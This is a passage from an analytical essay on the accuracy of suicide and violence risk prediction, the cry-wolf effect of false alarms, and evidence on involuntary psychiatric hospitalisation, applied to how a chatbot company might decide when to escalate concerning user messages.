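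Reported results for teenagers may also be better than the programs would achieve in practice. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents*, found a pooled sensitivity of 80% for suicide attempts, but only five of the 42 studies they reviewed had tested a program on data from outside the original sample.

### Earlier attempts

The base-rate problem is much older than machine learning. In *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), Rosen argued that suicide is hard to predict because it is so infrequent, and that the same limits apply to any infrequent event. In *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983), Alex Pokorny tested prediction on 4,800 men admitted to a veterans' hospital in Houston. He rated them on most of the measures that earlier researchers had linked to suicide, and classed 803 as high-risk.

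*Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) reports that 30 of the 803 high-risk men died by suicide over the next five years, as did 37 of the other 3,997. The high-risk men died by suicide at about four times the rate of the others, but 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false and more than half of the suicides were in the lower-risk group. Pokorny was willing to miss half of the suicides, but he thought the number of false positives made the method unworkable.

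*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 365 studies from 50 years of research. According to *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026), the review found that any single risk factor predicted only slightly better than chance and that prediction had not improved over those 50 years. Clinicians weigh several factors together, so studies that combine factors are a fairer test.

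Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, pooled 102 models covering 20 million people and almost 107,000 suicides. Sensitivity was 44% and specificity 84%. In the cohort studies, about 34 of every 35 positive predictions were false. Pokorny's counts give nearly identical figures, a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 84%. The populations and follow-up periods differ, so the match is partly luck, but it is hard to see much progress. The 2021 figures may overstate accuracy, because researchers tested the models on the same deaths they had used to fit them.

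The newer programs that Spittal and colleagues pooled seem better on specificity, which was 95% at a similar sensitivity, but worse on the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who came to harm had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It was 0.69 for suicide in the cohort studies pooled by Spittal and colleagues and 0.79 in the analysis by Corke and colleagues. Spittal and colleagues concluded that the programs were no better than the old rating scales.

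Clinicians do not clearly predict better than algorithms. In Corke and colleagues' data, clinical judgement had an odds ratio of 4.7 and machine learning 11.6, though the estimates were too imprecise to establish a difference. Teismann and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues of clinicians' predictions of self-injury after patients left hospital. The clinicians had judged 70% of the patients who later injured themselves not to be at risk, and about 80% of those they judged to be at high risk did not injure themselves. The earlier example of human review assumed far greater accuracy than these clinicians achieved when forecasting. Reviewers might reach that accuracy when they are deciding whether a message describes a present emergency.

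### Predicting tonight instead of this year

Most of these figures cover months or years. Predictions over shorter periods produce more false positives for each correct one, because a patient flagged in May who dies in October counts as a false positive if the prediction covers only May. Teismann and colleagues estimated this ratio for patients leaving psychiatric hospital, assuming a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. They calculated about 77 false positives for each correct prediction of suicide over a year, 660 over a week, and 4,600 over a day. The daily figure is rough because they had no daily suicide rate and used the weekly one. With a likelihood ratio of 10, it would fall to about 1,240.

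For this reason an AI cannot use a one-year probability directly when deciding whether to send the police. The 17% for patients treated for self-harm is above the 16% at which dispatch became the best response in the earlier table of costs, but it covers 12 months, and a police visit tonight can prevent little of the harm that would occur months later. Even among patients just discharged from psychiatric hospital, a 16% probability of death in the coming week would require evidence about 340 times as likely in someone about to die as in anyone else. In the general population, the evidence would have to be about 100,000 times as likely.

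Teismann and colleagues hold accuracy constant as the prediction period gets shorter. This suits a score built from old records, because a diagnosis from 2019 is little help in identifying which week is dangerous. But a message that includes "tonight" and a method may be strong evidence of when the danger is, so its likelihood ratio could be much higher for the next day than for the next year.

### Violence and stated threats

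Rosen's argument applies to violence too. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, pooled 73 samples containing nearly 25,000 people. Among people the instruments flagged as a risk, a median of 41% offended violently, while 91% of those rated low-risk did not. The 41% is far higher than the figures for suicide because offending was more common, with about a quarter of the people in the samples offending during follow-up. The instruments were not unusually good at ranking people, with a median area under the curve of 0.72. The 41% would be far too high for chatbot users, most of whom have no history of violence.

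A chatbot is also more likely to see a threat than a criminal record. The *Safe School Initiative* (2002), a study by the United States Secret Service and Department of Education, examined 37 attacks on American schools. In 81% of the attacks, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning it, but only 17% of the attackers had threatened their target directly. A chatbot could now receive the kind of warning that those other people did. A policy that responded only to explicit threats against a named person would have missed most of these attackers.

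The investigators started from attacks, so their figures resemble a sensitivity. They could not count the students who said similar things but never attacked anyone, and nobody can calculate a predictive value without that number. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, 80% of such users mention it, and one in 1,000 other users writes something that looks the same, perhaps for a thriller or a game. The likelihood ratio is then 800, far higher than any in the pooled suicide studies, but fewer than one in 100 flagged users is planning an attack.

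### Should a risk score decide who gets care?

Researchers on both sides of this dispute largely accept the same figures. A 2015 study by Ronald Kessler and colleagues examined nearly 54,000 American soldiers in the year after they left a psychiatric hospital. The 5% with the highest predicted risk accounted for just over half of the suicides. Supporters of prediction find it remarkable that so many of the deaths occurred in such a small group. Nielssen and colleagues point out that only 1.3% of these high-risk soldiers died by suicide.

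Teismann and colleagues report that the self-harm guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidelines for England, tells clinicians not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide. Clinicians are also told not to use these categories to decide who should be treated or discharged. Spittal and colleagues agree, having checked the programs against 12 accepted principles for medical screening and found that the programs met one and partly met another. They would rather have staff assess every self-harm patient's needs and offer all of them effective aftercare.

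Nielssen and colleagues argue that it is wrong to impose a harmful or coercive intervention on a group in which nearly everybody is a false positive. They also find it hard to justify withholding an effective, harmless intervention from low-risk patients, who are still far more likely to die by suicide than the general public. In both cases, the risk score should not determine who receives the intervention.

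This is less persuasive where there isn't enough care for everyone. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), including Kessler, estimated how accurate a score must be to justify spending money on the people it flags. They simulated the lifetimes of American adults who had a primary care doctor, and compared two interventions: a safety plan (a written list of steps for a crisis) followed by a few telephone calls, and cognitive behavioural therapy (a structured talking treatment). They counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in full health. At 95% specificity, the minimum requirements were as follows.

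| Intervention | Reduction in attempts | Yearly cost per person | Sensitivity | Predictive value for attempts | Predictive value for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and calls | 17% | $96 | 17% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 53% | $1,088 | 36% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Three existing models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at that specificity, so all three were accurate enough for the telephone calls and at least one was accurate enough for the therapy. A model with a sensitivity of 25% would lower the population's suicide rate only modestly, from 15.3 to 14.8 per 100,000 people a year if doctors used it to offer the calls, and to 13.8 if they used it to offer therapy.

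Ross and colleagues' results are close to what the formula *c*/(*eH*) predicts. Halving the effectiveness of the calls doubled the required predictive value for attempts, from 0.8% to 1.6%. Halving the population's suicide risk hardly changed the required predictive value, but doubled the sensitivity needed to reach it, from 17% to 34%.

A predictive value of 0.1% for suicide, which Spittal and colleagues gave as an example of poor performance, would therefore be enough to justify the telephone calls, but not anything like a police visit. Ross and colleagues included the cost of staff and patients' time, but they had no primary care data on harms such as stigma and assumed no such harms occurred. Their estimates of effectiveness came mostly from people who had gone to an emergency department, often after an attempt, and the calls may do less for somebody who never asked for help. Under a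 stricter limit of $50,000, a model would need a sensitivity of 57% to justify the calls, and none of the three reached that.

In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) disagree with how critics frame the question and argue that tools should report a probability instead of a category, so that a clinician can use a low threshold for a phone call and a higher one for hospital admission. They also criticize the field for almost entirely ignoring calibration. Two tools can rank patients equally well even if one states probabilities ten times too high, which makes its probabilities unsafe to compare with a threshold. Their example, OxSATS, uses 11 items to estimate the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm, and it was well calibrated in patients outside the group used to build it.

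Much of the disagreement is about what happens to people with low scores. Ross and colleagues modelled using a score to add telephone calls for people who would otherwise get nothing, which leaves those it misses no worse off than before. NICE warns most strongly against a hospital using a score to send people home, because that withdraws care from the group in which more than half of the suicides may occur. Neither side can yet cite a trial showing that a prediction tool saves lives, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel, who support the tools, knew of no study that had measured how using one affects patients.

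### What carries over to a conversation

The same arithmetic applies to chatbots, but the accuracy figures mostly do not. Some of the studies that Spittal and colleagues pooled analysed text, but it came from medical records, where a clinician had already decided what was worth writing down. A chatbot usually has no such record. The most common predictor in the models that Corke and colleagues reviewed, used in 68 of 102, was a previous suicide attempt or self-harm. A chatbot has this information only if the user mentions it.

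An AI can read the user's own words, and some messages require little forecasting because they describe an emergency that has already begun, such as "I have just taken all the tablets." The speaker could be a character in a novel, but few people write such a sentence about themselves without meaning it. Someone who does is more like a caller to an ambulance service than a patient whose records put them in the top 5% for predicted risk.

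Thoughts of suicide are much weaker evidence. Teismann and colleagues cite a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years after asking how often they had thought about being dead or hurting themselves. About one in 3,000 of those who reported no such thoughts died by suicide, compared with ten in 3,000 of those who had them nearly every day. Even in the second group, 99.7% did not die by suicide. A classifier that recognised such thoughts perfectly would therefore still predict death poorly. Testing a classifier against psychologists' labels usually shows only that it can recognise the thoughts.

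A chatbot's ability to detect suicide risk is also limited when people do not disclose suicidal thoughts. Teismann and colleagues report that 50% to 60% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour do not disclose them, and that 11% to 17% of people who have attempted suicide say they had no suicidal thoughts or plan beforehand. A classifier's measured sensitivity does not account for people who stay silent, although people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a person.

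Some help doesn't depend on prediction. Teismann and colleagues describe a "needs-based" approach, in which the clinician asks what is driving the crisis and what would make the patient feel safer, instead of estimating the chance of death. A chatbot could ask the man with the resignation letter the same questions, whatever his risk score.

They also describe a "severity-based" approach, which looks at how intense the suicidal thoughts are now and how close the person is to acting on them. Its supporters invoke a precautionary principle that failing to act is unacceptable when a threat to life is plausible but nobody can quantify it. Doctors likewise investigate chest pain before they know its cause. The man's message could plausibly be a threat to his own life, so the principle calls for action, but it doesn't specify which action. Asking him what he means and sending the police would both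 satisfy it. To choose between them, the AI still needs at least a rough idea of how likely he is to die by Friday.

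## What false alarms do to the people who receive them

When an AI raises an alarm about the man with the resignation letter, a company reviewer, a crisis counsellor, his sister or a police dispatcher has to decide whether to believe it. The earlier table gave each response a fixed value of *e*, the fraction of harm it averts, on the assumption that this person always acts. But the value of a true alarm also depends on how many false ones came before it, because a reviewer who has already closed 50 harmless cases that morning may close the next one without reading it properly.

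### Acting on alarms

Psychologists call this loss of response the cry-wolf effect. Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote *Cry Wolf* (1984), studied it by telling volunteers they would get painful electric shocks and then cancelling the shocks. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, he found that every false alarm made the warnings seem less trustworthy.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy.

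Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a student who answers a random quarter of them answers only a quarter of the true ones and makes the right decision 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for a student who ignores every alarm.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, asked 56 students to run a simulated chemical plant. Throughout the experiment, the alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied only how common faults were, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. By the second half of the experiment, students acted on about 16% of alarms when a tenth were true, and on almost all of them when at least 70% were. Of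 the 35 students who saw true alarms at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms. Staff could therefore act on a detector's alarms in a psychiatric clinic but ignore alarms from the same detector at a company whose users are mostly safe.

These students had good reason to ignore the alarms, because they lost as many points for a false alarm as for a miss. A reviewer who believes that a life is at stake should act at a much lower probability. But reviewers also have burdens of their own, such as a growing queue, while the benefit of acting goes to a stranger.

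Manzey and colleagues then let 80 other students check each alarm before deciding, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. In a third experiment, nearly doubling the time needed for a check made little difference. In a fourth, students had an additional task, and when 90% of alarms were false, they again began to ignore most alarms.

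An alert that lets a reviewer read the messages behind it should therefore hold attention better than a risk score alone, if the reviewer has time to read them. But checking the alarms took time from the students' other work. When half the alarms or fewer were true, students who could check them completed about 61 orders for chemicals, compared with 75 among students who couldn't.

### Trusting silence

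Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting that all is well when it doesn't. According to a theory Joachim Meyer developed in the early 2000s, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students who followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth had an alarm that gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

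Students with the perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds to respond to a true alarm, and those whose alarm missed failures took 0.37. Those who received false alarms took 1.69 seconds, although 56% of their alarms were true. They also followed the target less accurately before any alarm had sounded, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge, even though their alarm had never missed a failure. False alarms damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses damaged only reliance. However, each group had only about eight students, and Manzey and colleagues found no such effect of false alarms on reliance.

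People can benefit when they stop trusting that no alarm means no danger. Nautilus describes an online experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues in which people paid for protection against extreme seasons. Compared with people who received accurate forecasts, they bought less protection when forecasts were prone to false alarms, and more when forecasts often missed extreme seasons, whatever the forecast said. A parent who knows that a monitoring system misses cases may likewise keep asking how a child is.

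The greater danger for a chosen contact is trusting silence too much. Suppose the man's sister thinks there is a 20% chance that he is in danger, and knows the chatbot would alert her if it detected anything. If the detector had the 45% sensitivity and 95% specificity of the health-record programs, hearing nothing should lower her estimate only to about 13%. If the silence reassures her and she doesn't ring him, the system has made him less safe even though it raised no false alarm.

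### Hospitals, schools and police

Hospital staff receive automated alerts all day, which makes them a better comparison for company reviewers than students in a laboratory. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of prescription warnings. Many of those overrides were correct because the warning didn't matter for that patient, so the figures reflect poor alerts as much as tired doctors.

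Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, resembles a suicidal crisis in that the early signs are ambiguous and early action may save a life. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of health records software, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 18% of stays but caught only 33% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

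Wong and colleagues measured how accurate the alerts were, not how staff reacted to them. Still, a nurse on those wards would have learned that most alerts were wrong, and a nurse who assumed that patients without an alert were fine would have missed two thirds of the cases. Epic revised the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

School monitoring software is closer to the chatbot case because it searches young people's writing for signs of suicide and violence. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that software from the company Gaggle, which scans students' school accounts, flagged about 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, and more than 200 of the alerts came from homework. Yet an alert that is right a third of the time is far more reliable than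 one that is right 1.8% of the time, as in the earlier example. School staff can also talk to the student, which is the kind of check that kept Manzey and colleagues' students attentive. But "non-issue" was the officials' own judgement, and it doesn't show how many students were really in danger or whether staff took later alerts less seriously.

Rana Sampson's *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for American police departments, estimated that between 94% and 98% of burglar alarm calls were false. In 2000, Salt Lake City stopped sending officers to burglar alarms until someone at the scene had confirmed a reason to come, and alarm calls to the police fell by about 90%. A police force that received thousands of unreliable reports from chatbots might adopt a similar rule, and the company's threshold would then no longer determine which people officers visited.

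### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, though the share varies by area. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, with other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of an area's warnings that were false raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

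They did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer by surveying people within a month of severe weather about what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. The coefficient in their model implies that ten extra percentage points of false alarms went with about 18% lower odds of acting.

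The result is puzzling because people hardly noticed the false alarms. Most areas had a false alarm ratio above 50%, but 65% of people rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10. These ratings didn't predict what people did. Perhaps people learn from false alarms without being able to report how many there were. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in some other way that affects how people respond.

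*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in four surveys and found that the actual false alarm ratio had no effect on whether they took shelter. Respondents who thought false alarms were frequent were more likely to take shelter. But the average ratio in the respondents' counties was about 87%, and for about 30% of respondents, every local warning in five years had been false. The surveys compared people who had unreliable warnings with people who had very unreliable ones, so they provide little evidence of how people would respond to a system that was right half the time.

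One laboratory experiment has been cited as evidence both for and against a cry-wolf effect. In 2015, LeClerc and Joslyn of the University of Washington had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads against ice. PreventionWeb described the work as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to people ignoring weather warnings. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), which models flood warnings, cites it as evidence against the effect, because the effects were so small that modestly reducing false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Both descriptions can be true, since a small effect may matter when warnings reach millions of people.

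Responses to tornado warnings are probably a better guide to how parents and chosen contacts will react to false alarms than to how reviewers will. A household hears a few warnings a year and can check them by looking out of the window, while a reviewer may see hundreds of alerts in a week. The experiments suggest that a heavy workload brings back the cry-wolf effect.

A single bad experience can still change what people do. In Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, a siren falsely announced in 2020 that the dam had failed, and seven more false alarms followed over four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and nobody else came. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But the director of the town's senior centre said the false alarms had left the centre better prepared.

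### How the number of alarms changes the threshold

*Socio-meteorology* argues that a warning threshold can be justified only if it takes the cry-wolf effect into account. An example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a company sends its reviewers 100 messages a day, each with a 20% probability of danger, and is considering sending 400 more with a probability of 3% each. Using the earlier values for a handoff, each review loses 2 units and prevents a loss of 100 if the danger is real. Reviewing a single message is therefore better than doing nothing when the probability of danger is above 2%, as it is in both groups. If the reviewers acted on every alarm, the first group would produce a net gain of 1,800 units a day and the second would add 400.

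Now suppose the reviewers act on 90% of alarms when they receive 100 a day but only 60% when they receive 500, and they can't tell the two groups apart. Alarms they don't act on have no effect, good or bad.

| Messages sent | Alarms acted on | Real cases reached | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group only | 90 | 18 | 1,620 |
| Both groups | 300 | 19.2 | 1,320 |

Sending the extra messages would reach about seven people in the second group but lose six in the first, so the reviewers would do 210 more reviews a day to reach about one more person. The extra messages would be worth sending only if each had at least a 4.25% probability of danger, more than twice the single-case threshold.

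More generally, let *p*₀ be the single-case threshold, *N* the number of alarms already sent and *T* the number of those that are real. If each extra alarm reduces the response to all alarms by a fraction *k*, the threshold for the next alarm is

*p* = *p*₀ + *k*(*T* − *p*₀*N*)

The term in brackets is positive whenever the existing alarms do more good than harm, so any loss of response raises the threshold. In the example, the first extra alarm would need a probability of about 3.5%. The threshold rises only because each new alarm weakens the response to the others, so if *k* is zero, it stays at *p*₀, even if reviewers ignore half of what they receive.

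The response rates here are invented, and a company would have to measure *k* for its own reviewers. A small *k* can still matter if the existing alarms reach many people in real danger. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queues that Lykouris and Weng modelled, but it would only partly relieve fatigue, because each reviewer would see fewer alarms but find them no more believable.

Raising the threshold also produces more misses. Simmons and Sutter estimated that false alarms and warning times had effects of about equal size on tornado casualties. They concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms. In a 2017 report by The Christian Science Monitor, *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons still saw merit in reducing false alarms. His earlier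 result suggests that the gain would be largest where forecasters can do this without missing more tornadoes.

### Can explanations and graded warnings preserve trust?

Many disaster researchers think the cry-wolf effect depends on how authorities handle a false alarm. PrepareCenter's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises authorities to explain why false alarms and near misses occur, and to state routinely how uncertain a warning is. Many people surveyed by Trainor and colleagues regarded a false alarm as a justified warning of something that happened not to occur. Barnes's paper on tornado false alarms cites studies in which the alarms did not reduce credibility when the public understood the reason for them or saw them as useful practice.

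The evidence that explanation changes behaviour is weaker. *VigiFlood* (2020) describes a game designed to teach people about flood alerts. Before playing, 18% of respondents said that a false alert made them less vigilant. The share who intended always to be vigilant rose from 59% to 68% after the game. Those percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 people, in which the rise would be three people. Intentions just after a game also may not last until the next flood.

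A suicide alert is also harder to explain afterward than a flood warning. A forecaster can show that the storm turned north. If the man tells his sister he was only talking about his job, she will probably treat the alert as a false alarm, and the company has no comparable evidence to show her. To explain the alert fully, the company would have to show her what he wrote, and he may have agreed to an alert but not to sharing his messages.

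Graded warnings have better support. LeClerc and Joslyn found that adding the probability of freezing to a forecast improved both compliance and decision quality. In the review example, suppose the reviewers still act on 300 of 500 alarms but can see the estimated probabilities. They could act on all 100 stronger alarms first and then on 200 weaker ones, for a net gain of 2,000 units instead of 1,320. The company should then send both groups, because the weaker alarms would no longer keep reviewers from acting on the stronger ones.

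That gain requires well-calibrated probabilities, reviewers who use them, and recipients who can adjust their response to the probability. A reviewer can read the urgent cases first, and a sister can text before she decides to drive over. The police can phone before they visit, but once officers are at the door, the man gets the same visit whether the report gave a probability of 20% or 80%.

Warnings that escalate in steps may work less well than a single graded one. Breznitz's *It's Now or Never* describes experiments in which three successive warnings led up to a shock over three minutes, and participants could protect themselves at any point. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. If parents and contacts behave the same way, a mild first alert may determine whether they act at all, and a company cannot count on those who dismissed it to respond to a stronger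 second alert.

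## What emergency intervention does to the person reported

Suppose the man's sister believes the alert and calls for help. Police officers take him to a hospital, where a doctor has to decide whether to hold him against his will. The earlier table of thresholds assumed that an emergency dispatch averts 40% of deaths and costs 50 units, but both figures were illustrations. Researchers have measured parts of each, mostly for the hospital stay.

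### Why raw comparisons mislead

*Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (Grossmann, Johansson and colleagues, 2025) followed all 72,275 people who left involuntary psychiatric care in Sweden between 2010 and 2020. About one in 400 died by suicide in the first month after discharge (a rate of 2,941 per 100,000 person-years). Over five years, their suicide rate was about 56 times that of the general population and 1.6 times that of psychiatric inpatients as a whole.

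These figures don't show that hospitals cause suicide, because doctors admit the people who already seem to be in most danger. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. *Beyond risk* (2025) adds that patients lose structure and therapeutic relationships when they leave hospital, and often wait for outpatient care to begin. If these changes explain the figures, the fault would lie with the aftercare.

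Hospitals probably protect people during their stay. Only 38 of the 2,104 suicides in the Swedish data happened in hospital. Stays averaged 26 days, so the suicide rate in hospital was roughly a quarter of the rate in the month after discharge. But a stay may only postpone a death, so a fair test has to continue after the patient goes home.

### A natural experiment in Pittsburgh

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) avoids the confounding by using differences between doctors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a worried relative can call a public hotline, and an official decides whether the person reported should go to an emergency department for evaluation. Police officers and physicians can order an evaluation without asking the official. The evaluating doctor may then hold the patient for up to five days, and a court can extend the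 stay.

Doctors in these departments take the most urgent patient waiting when they finish a case, so chance largely determines which doctor on a shift sees a new patient. Some doctors hospitalise far more readily than others, from 64% of patients for a doctor at the 5th percentile to 93% for one at the 95th.

Suppose each of these two doctors sees 1,000 patients. The two groups should be equally ill on average, but the stricter doctor hospitalises 290 more people. If three more of that doctor's patients die, the extra hospitalisations probably caused those deaths, raising the risk of death among the 290 by about one percentage point (3/290). This method, called instrumental variables, estimates the effect only for patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would release. These cases, which Emanuel and colleagues call "judgment calls", made up about 43% of the sample. One doctor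 told Welle that he was "rarely" certain of his decision when he finished an evaluation.

The sample contained 16,630 first evaluations of adults under 65, carried out by 424 doctors at 14 hospitals between June 2014 and the end of 2023. About 78% ended in involuntary hospitalisation. The estimated outcomes for the judgement calls within three months of evaluation were as follows.

| Outcome within three months | If released | If hospitalised |
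|---|---|---|
| Violent-crime charge | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Hospitalising 100 of these patients therefore led to about one more death and two to three more people facing a violent-crime charge. An ordinary comparison of hospitalised and released patients in the same data showed no significant difference in either outcome. That comparison is confounded, and it may also average people whom hospitalisation helps with people whom it harms.

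Doctors usually referred the patients they released to outpatient services, so the study compares hospitalisation with a milder response rather than with no response, which is the comparison the formula for several responses needs. Relative to release with a referral, the fraction of deaths averted by hospitalisation, *e*, was about −0.9. With a negative *e*, no probability of suicide or overdose would be high enough to justify holding these patients to prevent it.

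Lost work and housing may explain part of the harm. Earnings fell by $1,128, or 19%, in the quarter after hospitalisation, mainly among people who stayed longer than five days. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, the share using one rose by 1.5 percentage points in the following month. Hospitalisation did not detectably increase use of outpatient care or prescribed medication. If the man with the resignation letter starts a new job on Monday, a five-day hold from Thursday would make him miss his first day.

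### How far the result can be trusted

Freddie deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, questioned whether patients see a random doctor. Welle replied in an interview with the psychiatry writer Aftab, *Q&A with Pim Welle on the New York Fed Staff Report*, that the claim of random assignment covers only first evaluations within a given shift. Patients' recorded characteristics helped predict whether a doctor hospitalised them, but did not help predict how strict their doctor was. This supports Welle, though only for the characteristics that were recorded.

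The assumption that doctors affect the outcomes only by deciding whom to hospitalise is harder to check. It is plausible for patients who stay, because different staff treat them on the ward. But a doctor who is reluctant to hospitalise may also do more for the patients who go home, perhaps by ringing their families. Some of the benefit of that care would then appear in the study as a benefit of not being hospitalised.

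The outcomes are also imperfect measures of danger. A charge does not prove that a crime took place, and the combined count of suicides and overdoses does not show how much of the increase was suicide. Among patients referred by police, hospitalisation had no detectable effect on violent-crime charges. Emanuel and colleagues suggest that officers may arrest some of these people if the doctor releases them, which would hide an effect.

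The county also hospitalises an unusually high share of the people it evaluates. In 2012 a mentally ill man shot and killed two people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital, according to the paper, and the attack probably made doctors more cautious. In a place with a lower hospitalisation rate, the judgement-call cases would involve different people, who might benefit from being hospitalised.

### Which patients hospitalisation helps

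*Estimated Average Treatment Effect of Psychiatric Hospitalization in Patients With Suicidal Behaviors* (Ross, Bossarte and colleagues, 2024) analysed 196,610 visits by American veterans to emergency or urgent care for suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. Doctors hospitalised the patient in 71.5% of these visits. After adjustment for differences in patients' records, 11.9% of the hospitalised patients and 12.0% of the others attempted suicide within a year. In terms of *e*, hospitalisation averted about 1% of attempts, with a confidence interval from 3% averted to 2% added.

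Results varied widely around that average. Among veterans who had attempted suicide within the past day, hospitalisation was associated with a risk 6.9 to 9.6 percentage points lower, depending on their diagnosis. For most of those who had only suicidal thoughts, or who had attempted suicide two to seven days earlier, it made no detectable difference. When the researchers combined many patient characteristics, they estimated that hospitalisation lowered the risk for 28.1% of patients and raised it for 24.0%. They calculated that choosing whom to hospitalise on this basis might reduce attempts by 16% and hospitalisations by 13%.

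According to *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (2025), numerous earlier observational studies and two small experiments also failed to detect an average effect. But Ross and colleagues could adjust only for what the records contained. A doctor may hospitalise a veteran because he looks desperate in a way the records miss, which would make hospitals appear less useful than they are. The HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, lists this kind of bias among the study's acknowledged limitations. About 90% of the patients were men, and the outcome included non-fatal attempts.

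The two studies suggest, but don't establish, that hospitalization helps people in clear emergencies and harms those in borderline cases. In Pittsburgh, around half of the judgement calls involved a reported suicide attempt, roughly the same share as in the whole sample, though the paper doesn't give the timing of those attempts.

Coercion may be another reason for the difference. Every hospitalisation in the Pittsburgh study was involuntary, while the veterans study covered psychiatric hospitalisation in general. *Suicide-preventive compulsory admission is not a proportionate measure* argues that compulsory admission has more potential to increase suicidality than admission in general, and that it is disproportionate for most people if its main purpose is to prevent suicide. That conclusion is reasonable for patients like those in the judgement-call cases, but harder to defend for someone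 who attempted suicide hours ago and refuses to stay.

### Average and marginal effects

Economists distinguish the average effect of a treatment from its marginal effect, which is the effect on the last person to receive it. For an escalation threshold, that person is the one just above the cutoff, and lowering the cutoff slightly adds more people like them.

Suppose a company sends emergency services to 100 users. Fifty have described an overdose in progress. Half of them would die without help, and a dispatch prevents 60% of those deaths. The other 50 have written something ambiguous. Of these, 20% would die without help, and a dispatch prevents only 10% of those deaths, because officers find most of them calm and leave. Of the 35 people who would have died, the dispatches save 16, so the average *e* is 46%.

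If a dispatch causes a loss of 50 units and a death counts as 1,000, that average gives a threshold of about 11%, and both groups are above it. But for the ambiguous group, each dispatch causes a loss of 50 units and prevents a loss of only 20. This group falls below its own threshold of 50%, so the company should use a milder response for it. A manager who looked only at the average would think the programme was successful and might expand it.

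A company that relies on an average can also be too cautious about intervening. The veterans study found almost no average benefit from hospitalisation, and a policy based on that figure alone would hospitalise nobody, not even people who had attempted suicide within the past day.

The Pittsburgh estimate is closer to what a threshold requires because it describes people about whom decision-makers disagree. Emanuel and colleagues also tried to measure how the effect differs between patients most doctors would hospitalise and patients fewer would, but the results were too imprecise to use. Doctors' disagreement also doesn't imply a middling probability of danger, since two doctors may agree that a patient has a 10% chance of dying and still disagree about whether hospitalisation would help.

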